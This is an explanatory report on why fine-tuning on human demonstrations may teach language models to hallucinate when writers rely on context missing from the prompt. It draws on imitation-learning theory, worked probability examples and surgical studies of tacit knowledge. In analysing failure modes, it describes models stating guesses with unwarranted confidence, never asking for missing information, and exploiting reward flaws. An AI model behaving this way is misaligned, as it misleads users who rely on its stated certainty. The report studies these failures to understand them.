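# Whether human demonstrations can carry all the context a language model needs to be fine-tuned without learning to hallucinate

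## The proposal and what it is meant to fix

A large language model uses the text so far to compute the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and may not answer a question put to it. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, part of an online textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue it with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

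Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gets the model to answer. Developers collect demonstrations, each of them a prompt paired with an answer that the model should copy, and go on training. They keep the cross-entropy loss of pretraining but usually count only the tokens of the answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

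where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. Training changes $\theta$ to make $L$ smaller. If the answer contains a year to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, that token adds about 4.6 to the loss; at a probability of 0.5 it adds only 0.7. Nothing in the formula records how the writer came by the year. The writer may have read it in the prompt, remembered it from school or looked it up in a file that the model will never see, and the sum comes out the same.

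Models can also write demonstrations. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that about 10,000 good human-written examples could once produce a state-of-the-art model, whereas most fine-tuning data now comes from other models. Developers still need people for novel tasks, and Lambert's examples are professional work in healthcare and law. Writers in those fields presumably know a good deal that the prompt does not contain.

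"Hallucination" covers two different faults. A claim may be false about the world, or it may lack support in a source that the user supplied. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate both in their survey, *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*. In one example, a model names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, whose mother was actually Dulce of Barcelona. In another, they gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. It answered Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mention, so the answer would be unfaithful to its source even if it were correct.

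In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter use of the word "hallucination". They judge an answer against the model's training data and prompt, so a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. Few people outside the field would use the word this way, but the standard is useful here because the explanation that follows is about claims for which the model has no basis, including those that happen to be true. This report covers both senses by defining a hallucination as a false or baseless claim stated as fact.

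### How copying could teach a model to make things up

The explanation appeared at least as early as December 2021, in an online post about behaviour cloning, an older name for training a system to copy an expert. A model that copies someone better informed has to guess the information that person had, and then acts as confidently as if it had that information too.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the better-known version in an April 2023 lecture at Berkeley titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*. According to the news site The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained network as holding a kind of knowledge graph, a store of facts and the links between them, and fine-tuning as teaching the network a function that operates on this store. Suppose a demonstration pairs the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If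 the pretraining text already contained that fact, the example teaches the model to look up and output what it has stored, rather than teaching it a new fact.

Now suppose the question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, the answer is *Solo*, and the pretraining text never mentioned the film. The loss still pushes the model towards the right title, but the model has no stored fact to look up, so it learns to produce a title without having one. By Schulman's account, this trains the model to hallucinate even though the demonstration is correct.

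In a note of the same month, the language researcher Yoav Goldberg (2023) added a step that this argument needs. When a demonstration gives an answer outside the model's knowledge, the model may simply memorise that pair, which does little harm or good. Or it may generalise, as developers hope it will from every other example, and learn to answer without knowledge. How much harm the gap does therefore depends on which of these happens in practice, and only experiments can settle that. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model must answer from memory, and considers supervised training very effective where the prompt contains a text to work from. That limit seems too generous to SFT, because if the writer of a summary adds a detail that isn't in the text, the demonstration has the same defect as the one about *Solo*.

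Ideally, annotators would write only what the model already knows, but Schulman objected that they usually cannot tell what that is. Letting a stronger model write the answers, as in the Alpaca dataset of 52,000 examples, does not help either. Schulman predicted that a smaller model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often. Goldberg adds that the smaller model may make the opposite error and copy an "I don't know" about something it does know. Zhang and colleagues raise much the same objection to adding honest refusals to the training data, since an annotator's refusal reflects what the annotator does not know rather than what the model does not know.

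All this assumes that a model has some usable signal of whether it knows something. Schulman thought it does, at least for simple questions. The evidence that Zhang and colleagues review is mixed. Some experiments found that models can judge whether their own answers are correct, while others found that models were much more confident than accurate. Without such a signal, the difference between the two film questions would matter much less, because a model that cannot tell recall from guesswork cannot learn to stop where recall ends.

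Schulman's main remedy was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, a confident correct answer earns +1, a hedged correct one +0.5, an uninformative one 0, a hedged wrong one −2 and a confident wrong one −4. Schulman also wanted models to retrieve and cite sources for their claims.

### Writing everything into the prompt

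Another remedy keeps SFT but repairs the demonstrations. If the trouble comes from information the writer has and the model lacks, the writer can put that information into the prompt. The December 2021 post already described this idea but called it very impractical, because so much of the information in ordinary interactions stays implicit. A May 2023 introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which retold Schulman's argument, went further, stating that annotators could in theory include all the context they know with each prompt but that this is impossible in practice. Neither text supports its verdict with an experiment.

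Yet a milder form of the same idea is routine advice. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, a guide for developers, tells them to make sure that each example contains all the information the response needs. OpenAI's illustration is a model that should compliment users on their personal traits. If the training answers praise traits that the preceding conversation never mentioned, the model may learn to invent them. (OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and is winding it down, as OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* page explains, but the advice applies to anyone who fine-tunes a model.)

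The remedy's one real attraction is that nobody has to find out what the model knows. If annotators write down everything that went into an answer, they cover the facts the model lacks, along with some redundant ones it already has. They only need to know what they themselves used, though whether people do know that is a separate question.

For example, a customer asks a shop, "Where is my order?" The support agent opens the customer's record, sees that the parcel left on Tuesday and is waiting at a depot, and replies that it will arrive on Friday, with an apology for the delay. The shop later fine-tunes a model on its old correspondence, using customers' questions as prompts and agents' replies as answers. The record is hidden context, meaning information that the demonstrator used but that is in neither the prompt nor the model's weights. A model that copies many such replies learns to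 answer "Where is my order?" with a day of the week and an apology, even though it has no grounds for choosing any particular day.

The shop can repair the example in two ways. It can supply the hidden context by pasting the record into the prompt, so that the model can read "Friday" there. Or it can remove whatever depends on the hidden context from the answer, so that the reply becomes, for example, a request for the order number. Removing makes the answer less useful, since the customer wanted a date. Supplying means the shop must also put the record in the prompt when real customers write, because the model has learned to read the date from it.

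Supplying the missing context may also fall short. Perhaps the agent promised Friday because that depot usually clears its backlog in two days, or apologised at length because the same customer had complained the month before. Neither fact is in the record, and the agent might not think to mention either. If so, the prompt would look complete, but the answer would still depend partly on information missing from it.

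A model with more pretraining text might well have known about the film *Solo*, but no amount of public text would have included the order record showing where one customer's parcel was on a Wednesday. This difference matters for the remedy, because larger models may shrink the gap in general knowledge without shrinking the gap in private, local or momentary information.

### Four claims inside one sentence

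The case for the remedy, together with the verdict against it, fits into a sentence or two, and it is easy to accept or reject the whole at once. It contains four claims, any of which could fail without the others:

- The gap between what the demonstrator knew and what the model has causes hallucination.
- Full context in the prompt would close the gap, and the hallucination would go away with it.
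- People cannot write out the full context.
- When they leave something out, nobody notices.

Whether annotators can fill the gap hardly matters if it does little harm, for instance because models mostly memorise the odd examples. Even if the gap does great harm, filling it may not help much, since a model can have the record in its prompt and still state something else. Saying that annotators "cannot" provide full context also sets a strict standard. An annotator who records nine tenths of what they used fails to meet it, but may have removed most of the damage.

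The claim that omissions go unnoticed is the one that would make partial success dangerous. It is plausible during training, because the loss falls on an incomplete demonstration just as it does on a complete one, and no warning appears. For models in use, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) includes a test with questions that leave out which person or thing they are about. Of 471 attempted answers, only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted that something was missing, although 52.0% of the attempts were wrong. Hedges did not reliably mark the guesses either, since wrong answers included one 27.3% of the time when the question was incomplete and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that chance could easily produce. The count excludes replies in which a model asked for clarification, so models do sometimes react to a gap, but when they answer, they nearly always do so as if the question were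 complete. The test does not show whether they learned this from their demonstrations.

### Errors that no annotator causes

Even with perfect demonstrations, fine-tuning would start from a base model that already makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on a base model's errors that holds even when the pretraining text contains no falsehoods. The model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of using its own probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the rate of false output is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

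The bound depends on a weak form of calibration, which is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Pretraining tends to produce this. The bound would not apply to a model that answered "I don't know" to everything, and Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. The birthday example somewhat resembles the annotator's case, since the obituary's writer knew the birthday, which appeared only once in the model's training data. But no annotator was involved, and better demonstrations could at most teach the model to abstain after pretraining.

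Kalai and colleagues also blame the tests developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and penalising errors to match. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so the same guess would lose eight on average. Until graders make a change like this, developers who tune their models for high scores will favour guessing, whatever the demonstrations contained. Zhang and colleagues list other causes of hallucination, including false statements in the pretraining text, training that favours agreement with the user, and randomness in how models pick each word.

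So a fine-tuned model's hallucinations are little evidence about its demonstrations. A more informative comparison is to fine-tune two copies of the same base model on demonstrations that differ only in the context they leave out, then give both models the same test.

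## A worked example: copying an expert who knows where the prize is

Two boxes stand on a table, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Somebody tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model learns from records of many such rounds, but the records don't include what the expert was told. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses this "prize-or-frog" problem to show what happens when a model copies someone better informed.

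### Reading its own choice as evidence

Let $z$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that the expert opens and $o$ what comes out. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the expert always opens the right one. A model that sees only $a$ and $o$ therefore learns that

$$P(a=1)=P(a=2)=\tfrac12, \qquad P(o=\text{prize}\mid a)=1.$$

Both statements describe the expert correctly. An onlooker cannot predict which box the expert will open, but once the expert opens one, the onlooker can be sure it contains a prize.

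The problem arises when the model takes the expert's place. It picks each box half the time, which does no harm here, since nobody without the tip could do better. Suppose it picks box 1. In the records, the prize was in box 1 whenever the expert picked it, so the model now predicts with certainty that the prize is there. It would have been just as certain about box 2. This certainty is the error, because the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call it a self-delusion, since the model takes its own action as evidence about the world.

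Their correction is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which in causal reasoning means setting a variable from outside and so cutting it off from its usual causes. The notation $do(a)$ marks this. The expert's choice carried information about $z$ because the expert knew $z$. The model's choice has no such cause, so it should leave the odds where they were, with $P(z\mid do(a))=P(z)=\tfrac12$. The forecast then comes out right:

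$$P(o=\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_z P(o=\text{prize}\mid z,a)\,P(z)=1\cdot\tfrac12+0\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12.$$

The records alone don't give the model enough information to do this. In a different game, an assistant could slip the prize into whichever box the player chose. The expert's records would look exactly the same, but the choice would determine where the prize is, so certainty would be correct. To use the right calculation, the model needs information about whether the choice determined the prize's location or the reverse.

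If the model is given $z$, it opens the right box, and both calculations give the same forecast. Supplying the hidden context completely solves the problem in this example, but here the context is a single fact, and everyone knows which fact it is.

Over several rounds, the delusion reinforces itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, where machine 1 paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew machine 1 was the best but played it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model that didn't know which machine was best then imitated this expert for twenty rounds, and the paper shows three runs. In one, the uncorrected model played machine 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and won five times. In another it settled on machine 2, and it found machine 1 in only one run. With the correction, the model tried more machines in all three runs and came to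 favour machine 1.

Their numbers also show why the model kept playing the same machine after losing. When the expert plays machine 3, the odds that it is the good machine, rather than any one of the others, go up sixfold (0.6 against 0.1). A loss there divides those odds by three (0.25 against 0.75). So if the model mistakes its own play for the expert's, playing machine 3 and losing doubles the odds it gives that machine. With the correction, the same loss cuts the odds to a third.

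In a language model, the model's own earlier words take the place of the opened box. Ortega and colleagues let the hidden variable stand for whatever the human writers knew, intended or felt that the text does not show. A model continuing a text processes its own earlier words as if they too were written by people who had reasons for writing them. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a model that names Maxwell as an author and then receives that claim as part of its input at the next step. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small where the user's words make the hidden variable fairly plain, and large where they are vague. They did not measure it in a language model, and their example of a fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has twice said tacos is an imagined conversation.

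### The best possible copy

The two boxes are a special case of a general result. Write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the hidden context and $y$ for the answer, and let $p(y\mid x,z)$ be the probability that the expert gives answer $y$. A model $q$ sees only $x$. The copy with the lowest expected loss is

$$q^*(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

This is the average of the expert's answers over the possible hidden contexts, weighted by how likely each context is given the prompt. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves this for agents that see less of their surroundings than their teachers do. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves it for a language model's next token.

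One can see why by splitting the expected loss into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(Y\mid X)\right]=H(Y\mid X,Z)+I(Y;Z\mid X)+\mathbb{E}_X\left[\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,q)\right].$$

The first part is the variation in the expert's own answers when all the facts are fixed, such as different wordings of the same reply. The second is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much better one could predict the answer from the prompt and the hidden context than from the prompt alone. The third measures how far the model is from the average, and is zero when the two match. Only this third part depends on the model. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin et al., 2026) proves a similar split and notes that increasing the learner's capacity cannot remove the mutual information. In the two-box game, the mutual information is one bit, the entropy of a fair coin flip, or about 0.69 in the units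 of the training loss.

Both remedies for hidden context shrink $I(Y;Z\mid X)$. Supplying the context means moving part of $z$ into $x$, and removing it means changing $y$ so that it depends less on $z$. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind changes neither what $x$ contains nor how much $y$ depends on $z$.

The formula averages the probabilities of the answers, not their content. The copy of the two-box expert never gives the answer "it could be in either box", because the expert never gave it. Drawing an answer from $q^*$ is the same as drawing a value of $z$ from $p(z\mid x)$ and then answering as an expert who had seen that value would. The shop's model from the earlier example would name each delivery day about as often as the agents had, and as flatly.

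Real fine-tuning only approaches this. The proof by Weihs and colleagues assumes that the learner can represent every possible rule for acting on what it sees, and a real model also starts with habits from pretraining, perhaps including some hedging. The loss pushes the model toward the average, but a short fine-tuning run may stop well before reaching it.

### Two bits out of three

The prize game can also show how much an incomplete prompt helps. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, arranged in two rows of four. Three yes-or-no facts (three bits) identify the box: the row, the half of the row, and which of the two boxes in that half it is. The expert knows all three facts and always names one box.

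| Written in the prompt | Boxes still possible | Wrong answers | Loss that training cannot remove | Answers that express doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 87.5% | 3 bits | None |
| The row | 4 | 75% | 2 bits | None |
| The row and the half | 2 | 50% | 1 bit | None |
| All three facts | 1 | 0% | 0 bits | None |

With two of the three bits in the prompt, the copy is still wrong half the time. The first bit removes 12.5 percentage points of error, the second 25 and the last 50, so an annotator who writes down two thirds of the context removes less than half of the error. The copy's answers sound equally sure in every row of the table, because the expert named a box without hesitation each time.

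The harm from an incomplete prompt depends on what the missing information determines, and this example is harsher than many real ones. If the answer contained three separate details, each depending on one bit, a prompt that supplied two of the bits would let the copy get two details right and guess only the third. The example also makes the two remaining boxes equally likely. If one were 95% likely, a copy that samples in proportion to these odds would be wrong 9.5% of the time, and one that always picks the likelier box would be wrong 5% of the time.

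### Why the copy does not ask

In the game so far, a player without the tip can only guess. A real system could usually ask its user. Suppose finding the prize earns 1 point, finding the frog loses 1, and a player may give up 0.1 points to ask where the prize is. A player who asks ends up with 0.9 points, while one who flips a coin averages zero. The expert never asks because it already knows where the prize is, so asking has zero probability under the average and the copy never asks either.

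Leo Gao made this argument in his December 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, which gave an early version of the explanation. People have more common sense than the model, so they ask about common-sense facts much less often than the model should. A model trained to copy them asks as rarely as they do and guesses the rest.

Weihs and colleagues describe a version in which the copy scores below zero on average. An agent faces four doors. The first is worth 1 point, but opening it takes a long code that the agent would have to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one is worth 2 points and two are worth minus 2 each, in an order that changes every time. The expert knows which door is worth 2 and opens it. The copy picks one of those three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, although it would have gained 1 point by learning the code. With ten doors, the average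 loss is about 1.6 points. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) identifies the same cause: an expert who already knows the answer never demonstrates how to find it.

The door game also bears on Schulman's main remedy, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. Weihs and colleagues argue that in this game, imitation followed by reinforcement learning is strictly worse than reinforcement learning alone. The agent must first unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long. A language model's task is probably easier, because "I don't know" is a short phrase that occurs in its pretraining text. But reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces, and training on demonstrations by experts who always know the answer makes the model produce "I don't know" less often.

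Gao thought the worst part was that nothing signals the failure. If the annotators forget to include some context, the model will "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened." Developers see only the total loss during training, so they cannot tell how much of the remaining loss comes from the expert's freedom of wording and how much from context hidden from the model. Testing the model on more demonstrations by the same annotators does not help, because those omit the same context.

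How often the model admits ignorance depends on who wrote the demonstrations. If one expert in twenty had missed the tip and said so, the best copy would admit ignorance in one answer out of twenty, even though it never has the tip. A developer can detect the failure by asking the two-box model the same question twenty times, because the answers will split between the boxes, but a user who asks only once won't see this.

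### When the model knows more, or reckons worse

Demonstrators can also know less than the model. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey centred on robots, notes that a robot's sensors may record data more accurately and at a higher rate than its human teacher can. According to Gao, a language model that knows more than its demonstrators copies them in gathering information it does not need, then ignores what it knows to match their poorer decisions. Gao considers this wasteful but less dangerous, and adds that it may lead people to underestimate the model. The same model can have both problems, asking too little in subjects where the demonstrators know more than it does and too much where they know less.

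Adding information to the prompt doesn't help in this reverse case, or in a case where the human and the model have identical information. Gao imagines a task with a small penalty for using a calculator. The human and the model see the same numbers, but the human is better at mental arithmetic and so seldom uses the calculator. The model copies that habit and gets its sums wrong. If the model were better at arithmetic than the human, it would use the calculator more than it needed to. The prompt already contains every relevant fact, so an annotator could add only the answer itself. That would do the hard part for the model, and someone would have to do it again for every future user.

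Hossain and colleagues point out that the solution to a maths problem follows from the problem itself, so a sufficiently capable student could in principle infer it. On a strict reading, the solution adds no information and $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is zero. For a student who cannot solve the problem, however, the solution is as hidden as the prize. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a survey of this kind of training, also distinguishes information that the student can recover from its own input from information that it cannot. Whether something is hidden therefore depends on the particular model's abilities, which an annotator cannot judge from the prompt alone. The same issue arises for language models taught by a copy of themselves that has seen the solution, which are discussed later.

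### Whether "miscalibrated" is the right word

In one ordinary sense, Gao is wrong to call the copy miscalibrated in the post's title and to write that the training objective "fundamentally does not incentivize calibration". Over many rounds, the two-box copy names box 1 half the time, and the prize is in box 1 half the time. If its confidence in an answer means the share of its samples that give that answer, the copy is perfectly calibrated, because it is 50% confident and right 50% of the time.

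In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured language models' confidence in this way. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered without first reasoning step by step. The researchers attribute this to the loss. A model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right only 60% of the time could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its top answer, and training should find such an easy improvement. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss. They also compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version further trained on people's preferences between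 answers. This comparison covers a single family of models, but it is evidence against the idea that copying answers is what ruins calibration.

They found that models with further training of this sort were typically overconfident, whereas Gao had expected reinforcement learning to push models towards calibration. The outcome depends on how the reward scores answers. Suppose box 1 holds the prize 60% of the time. A copy that names the boxes in those proportions is right 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). A reward for correct answers alone teaches it to always name box 1, which raises its accuracy to 60% and its measured confidence to 100%. Schulman's proposed scoring scheme also takes hedging into account. In the even two-box game, it gives a confident guess −1.5 points on average, a hedged guess −0.75 and an uninformative answer 0, so the model would score best by admitting that it does not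 know. Gao's hope is reasonable for this second kind of reward, though the post warns that a model may learn to exploit flaws in any reward.

The copy's wording expresses too much certainty. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes a model's intrinsic uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again, from the uncertainty its words express, and calls a model faithful when the two match. The two-box copy would contradict itself half the time, yet it states every answer flatly. Yona and colleagues report that current models also typically sound sure when they are not. Adding the same hedge to every answer would not be enough. In their example, a model that reports 60% confidence in everything and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide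 which answers to trust.

Part of the original charge is correct. After opening a box, the copy predicts the prize with certainty and is right half the time, which is miscalibration. The same prediction was accurate when the expert chose the box, but it isn't when the model chooses. So if a model opens an answer with a guess and then builds on it, the opening guesses may be calibrated across many samples, while the rest of the answer has a certainty that only an informed writer could justify. The opening guess is better described as unhedged than as miscalibrated. This suggests that part of the problem can be fixed without any hidden context, because the variation among the model's own samples already reflects the doubt that its sentences leave out.

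### When later events reveal the hidden context

In a conversation, a few exchanges may give the model information it lacked at the start. Researchers on imitation learning have worked out when this lets a copy of an expert succeed. Weihs and colleagues put an agent in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The expert can see the goal and walks straight there. The copy sees only nearby squares, so it steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. Seeing either end reveals where the goal is, and the copy then goes directly to it. In a corridor that runs ten squares each way, with a view of one square, the random walk takes 81 steps on average to bring an end into view. Choosing one direction and keeping to it would take nine.

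*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which the hidden context stays fixed for a whole episode and later observations gradually reveal it. It compares learners that copy fixed records, as in supervised fine-tuning, with learners that act for themselves and get corrections or feedback on what they did. If the observations identify the context and early mistakes are repairable, the learners that act for themselves eventually perform as well as the expert on average. For learners that copy fixed records, the paper's bound on the gap from the expert adds up all the errors made along the way, and the paper proves that the gap can be that large in some tasks.

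In their five-machine game, learners trained on their own actions eventually matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Learners that copied from records succeeded in some settings but failed in similar ones, where they still chose the right machine only one time in five after 2,000 rounds. They then tested simulated running robots with a target speed that only the expert knew. The plain copy ran worse on average when it could see its last five steps. That history contained clues about the target, but also the copy's own past actions, which it tended to repeat.

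If the feedback is pure noise, neither method works. Changing contexts are also harder, because a clue about the last step may not apply to the next. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) likewise assumes that the context stays fixed within each episode. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) allows the context to vary and treats both earlier frameworks as special cases.

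Ortega and colleagues propose a training method for such tasks. The model chooses its own action, the expert then reveals the right one, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. This teaches the model not to treat its own choices as clues, but it requires an expert to be present during training. With a fixed set of demonstrations, the method fails as soon as the model picks box 2 in a round where the expert picked box 1, because the record doesn't show what would have happened next. A continuation from another round can't fill the gap, since the prize may have been elsewhere in that round. Ortega and colleagues left this case as an open problem and stressed that more data would not solve it without some assumption about the hidden variable.

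Having an expert comment on the learner's own attempts is not always enough either. *PAST* (2026) constructs a task in which the student writes a string of zeros and ones, and the string is correct only if all its digits are the same. The student starts out picking every digit at random. The teacher has seen the last digit of the student's attempt and recommends that digit at every position, which would produce a correct string every time. But the student can't tell in advance what the last digit will be, so the advice looks random to it, and the best it can learn is to keep picking digits at random. With ten digits, it succeeds about once in 500 tries, the same rate as before training.

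Corrections on a learner's own attempts also help for reasons unrelated to hidden context. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who knows no more than the learner but sometimes makes mistakes. To do as well as the expert would without the mistakes, a learner that copies fixed demonstrations may need a number of them that grows exponentially with the length of the task. A learner that can ask the expert what to do during its own attempts needs far fewer. So a model's improvement after its developers switch from fixed demonstrations to corrections of its own answers does not by itself prove that hidden context was the cause.

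A demonstration with one question and one answer cannot include any of this. The shop's customer may write back that the parcel did not come on Friday, but a model trained on single replies was not trained on such messages. By then, the delivery date it invented is already in the conversation, as if an agent had looked it up.

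## Surgeons and other experts asked to write down what they know

The expert in the two-box game knew one relevant fact and could have written it in one word. An annotator writing a medical or legal answer uses far more knowledge, and the proposal to put all of it into the prompt works only if the annotator can list it. Researchers in surgical education have tested a similar assumption, because trainees learn procedures largely from what surgeons tell them.

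The researchers use cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews that draw out the knowledge and decisions behind skilled performance. They record experts explaining a procedure, use the interviews to compile a fuller list of what it involves, and count how much of that list the explanation included.

### What the surgeons left out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons who each performed a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, while teaching a junior trainee. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and later let them describe the procedure again and add anything they had missed. An interviewer then reviewed the film and questioned each surgeon about their decisions. The researchers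 compiled 26 essential steps and 14 decisions from these interviews.

While teaching, the most thorough surgeon mentioned 61% of the steps, and the other two mentioned 46% and 50%. When the researchers gave credit only for explaining how to do a step, the scores fell to 50%, 30% and 26%. The surgeons described 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions, such as how much a doctor can push without causing harm.

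A later experiment at the same university, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), counts background knowledge separately. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. Three surgeons taught it on film and then gave interviews, three others gave only interviews, and the researchers compiled a list of 46 items.

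| Kind of item | On the list | Omitted while teaching (average) | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

Together, these figures mean that the surgeons conveyed about 18 of the 46 items, or 40%. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In the interview, they conveyed 20 items (44%) before the interviewer began to probe, so the distraction of teaching in front of a camera explains few of the omissions. Probing questions from a trained interviewer raised the average to 31 items (66%), which still left out a third of the list.

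Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found much the same with trauma surgeons. Four surgeons described from memory how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury to the main artery of the thigh, and left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Having instruments and visual aids in front of them helped five others describe the steps more completely. One surgeon, picked at random, was interviewed using cognitive task analysis, and the resulting description was about 70% more complete and accurate than the others. That comparison is weak because it rests on one interviewee, but its direction agrees with the cricothyrotomy results.

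Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to steps becoming automatic. After years of practice, surgeons no longer think about steps that once required attention, so they can't easily recall them when describing the task.

The percentages probably overstate how much annotators would omit. Each list combines the practice of several surgeons, so a surgeon could lose marks for leaving out a step that only a colleague takes, whereas an annotator need only record what went into their own answer. Annotators can also reread what they have written. In another respect, the percentages understate omissions, because the lists contain only what some surgeon eventually put into words and so leave out any knowledge that no surgeon could state.

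### What a fuller account costs

Fuller instruction seems to help learners. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the cricothyrotomy, sent each a write-up to correct, merged the corrected versions and sent them the merged version. They then randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to the usual course or to one that added this material. Those who took the fuller course scored an average of 17.75 out of 19 on an inanimate model, against 15.14 for the others. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test of knowledge.

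The comparison has two weaknesses. One of the six interviewed surgeons taught the fuller course while someone else taught the usual one, and the researchers derived the 19-point checklist from the same interviews as the fuller course. The trainees on the usual course still got about 80% of the points. They had watched a demonstration and practised with feedback, which evidently made up for much of what their teacher left unsaid.

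Getting a complete account from experts takes a lot of work. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that the colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, guidance from a European and an American surgical society, calls for interviews with typically more than 15 experts over three to six months. Researchers rarely consider one expert enough. In the meta-analysis *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, all seven articles that reported how expert knowledge was collected described interviewing several people and then reconciling their accounts.

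Spending 30 hours of this on each of 10,000 demonstrations would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 people working for a year, but the real total would be lower because general know-how needs writing down only once. A hospital could write one account of how its doctors write discharge letters and put it in every prompt. Someone would still have to list the facts about the patient for each letter, but at half an hour a letter, 10,000 letters would take 5,000 hours. That is expensive but possible. The harder question is how complete the half-hour lists would be.

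### Knowledge that nobody can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, gave the best-known argument that such lists can never be complete. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". The essay *Tacit knowledge* (2020) calls this line a manifesto, and the line's exact meaning is not obvious.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argues that a person can know a thing either by attending to it or by relying on it to attend to something else. Cyclists, for example, attend to riding and rely on dozens of small muscular movements to do it. They know how to make these movements, since they make them correctly, but cannot say what they are. Polanyi calls this second kind of knowledge tacit to the extent that the person cannot say what it consists of.

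By this definition, someone may still be able to put tacit knowledge into words, now or later. Polanyi accepts that studies of motion can identify some of the movements behind a skill, and denies that tacit means unconscious. The person who has the knowledge can be the worst placed to report it. In one experiment Polanyi cites, psychologists showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon anticipated the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong syllables when asked. The experimenters could have stated the rule in a few words. An annotator in the participants' position would sincerely give reasons in the prompt that had nothing to do with the answer.

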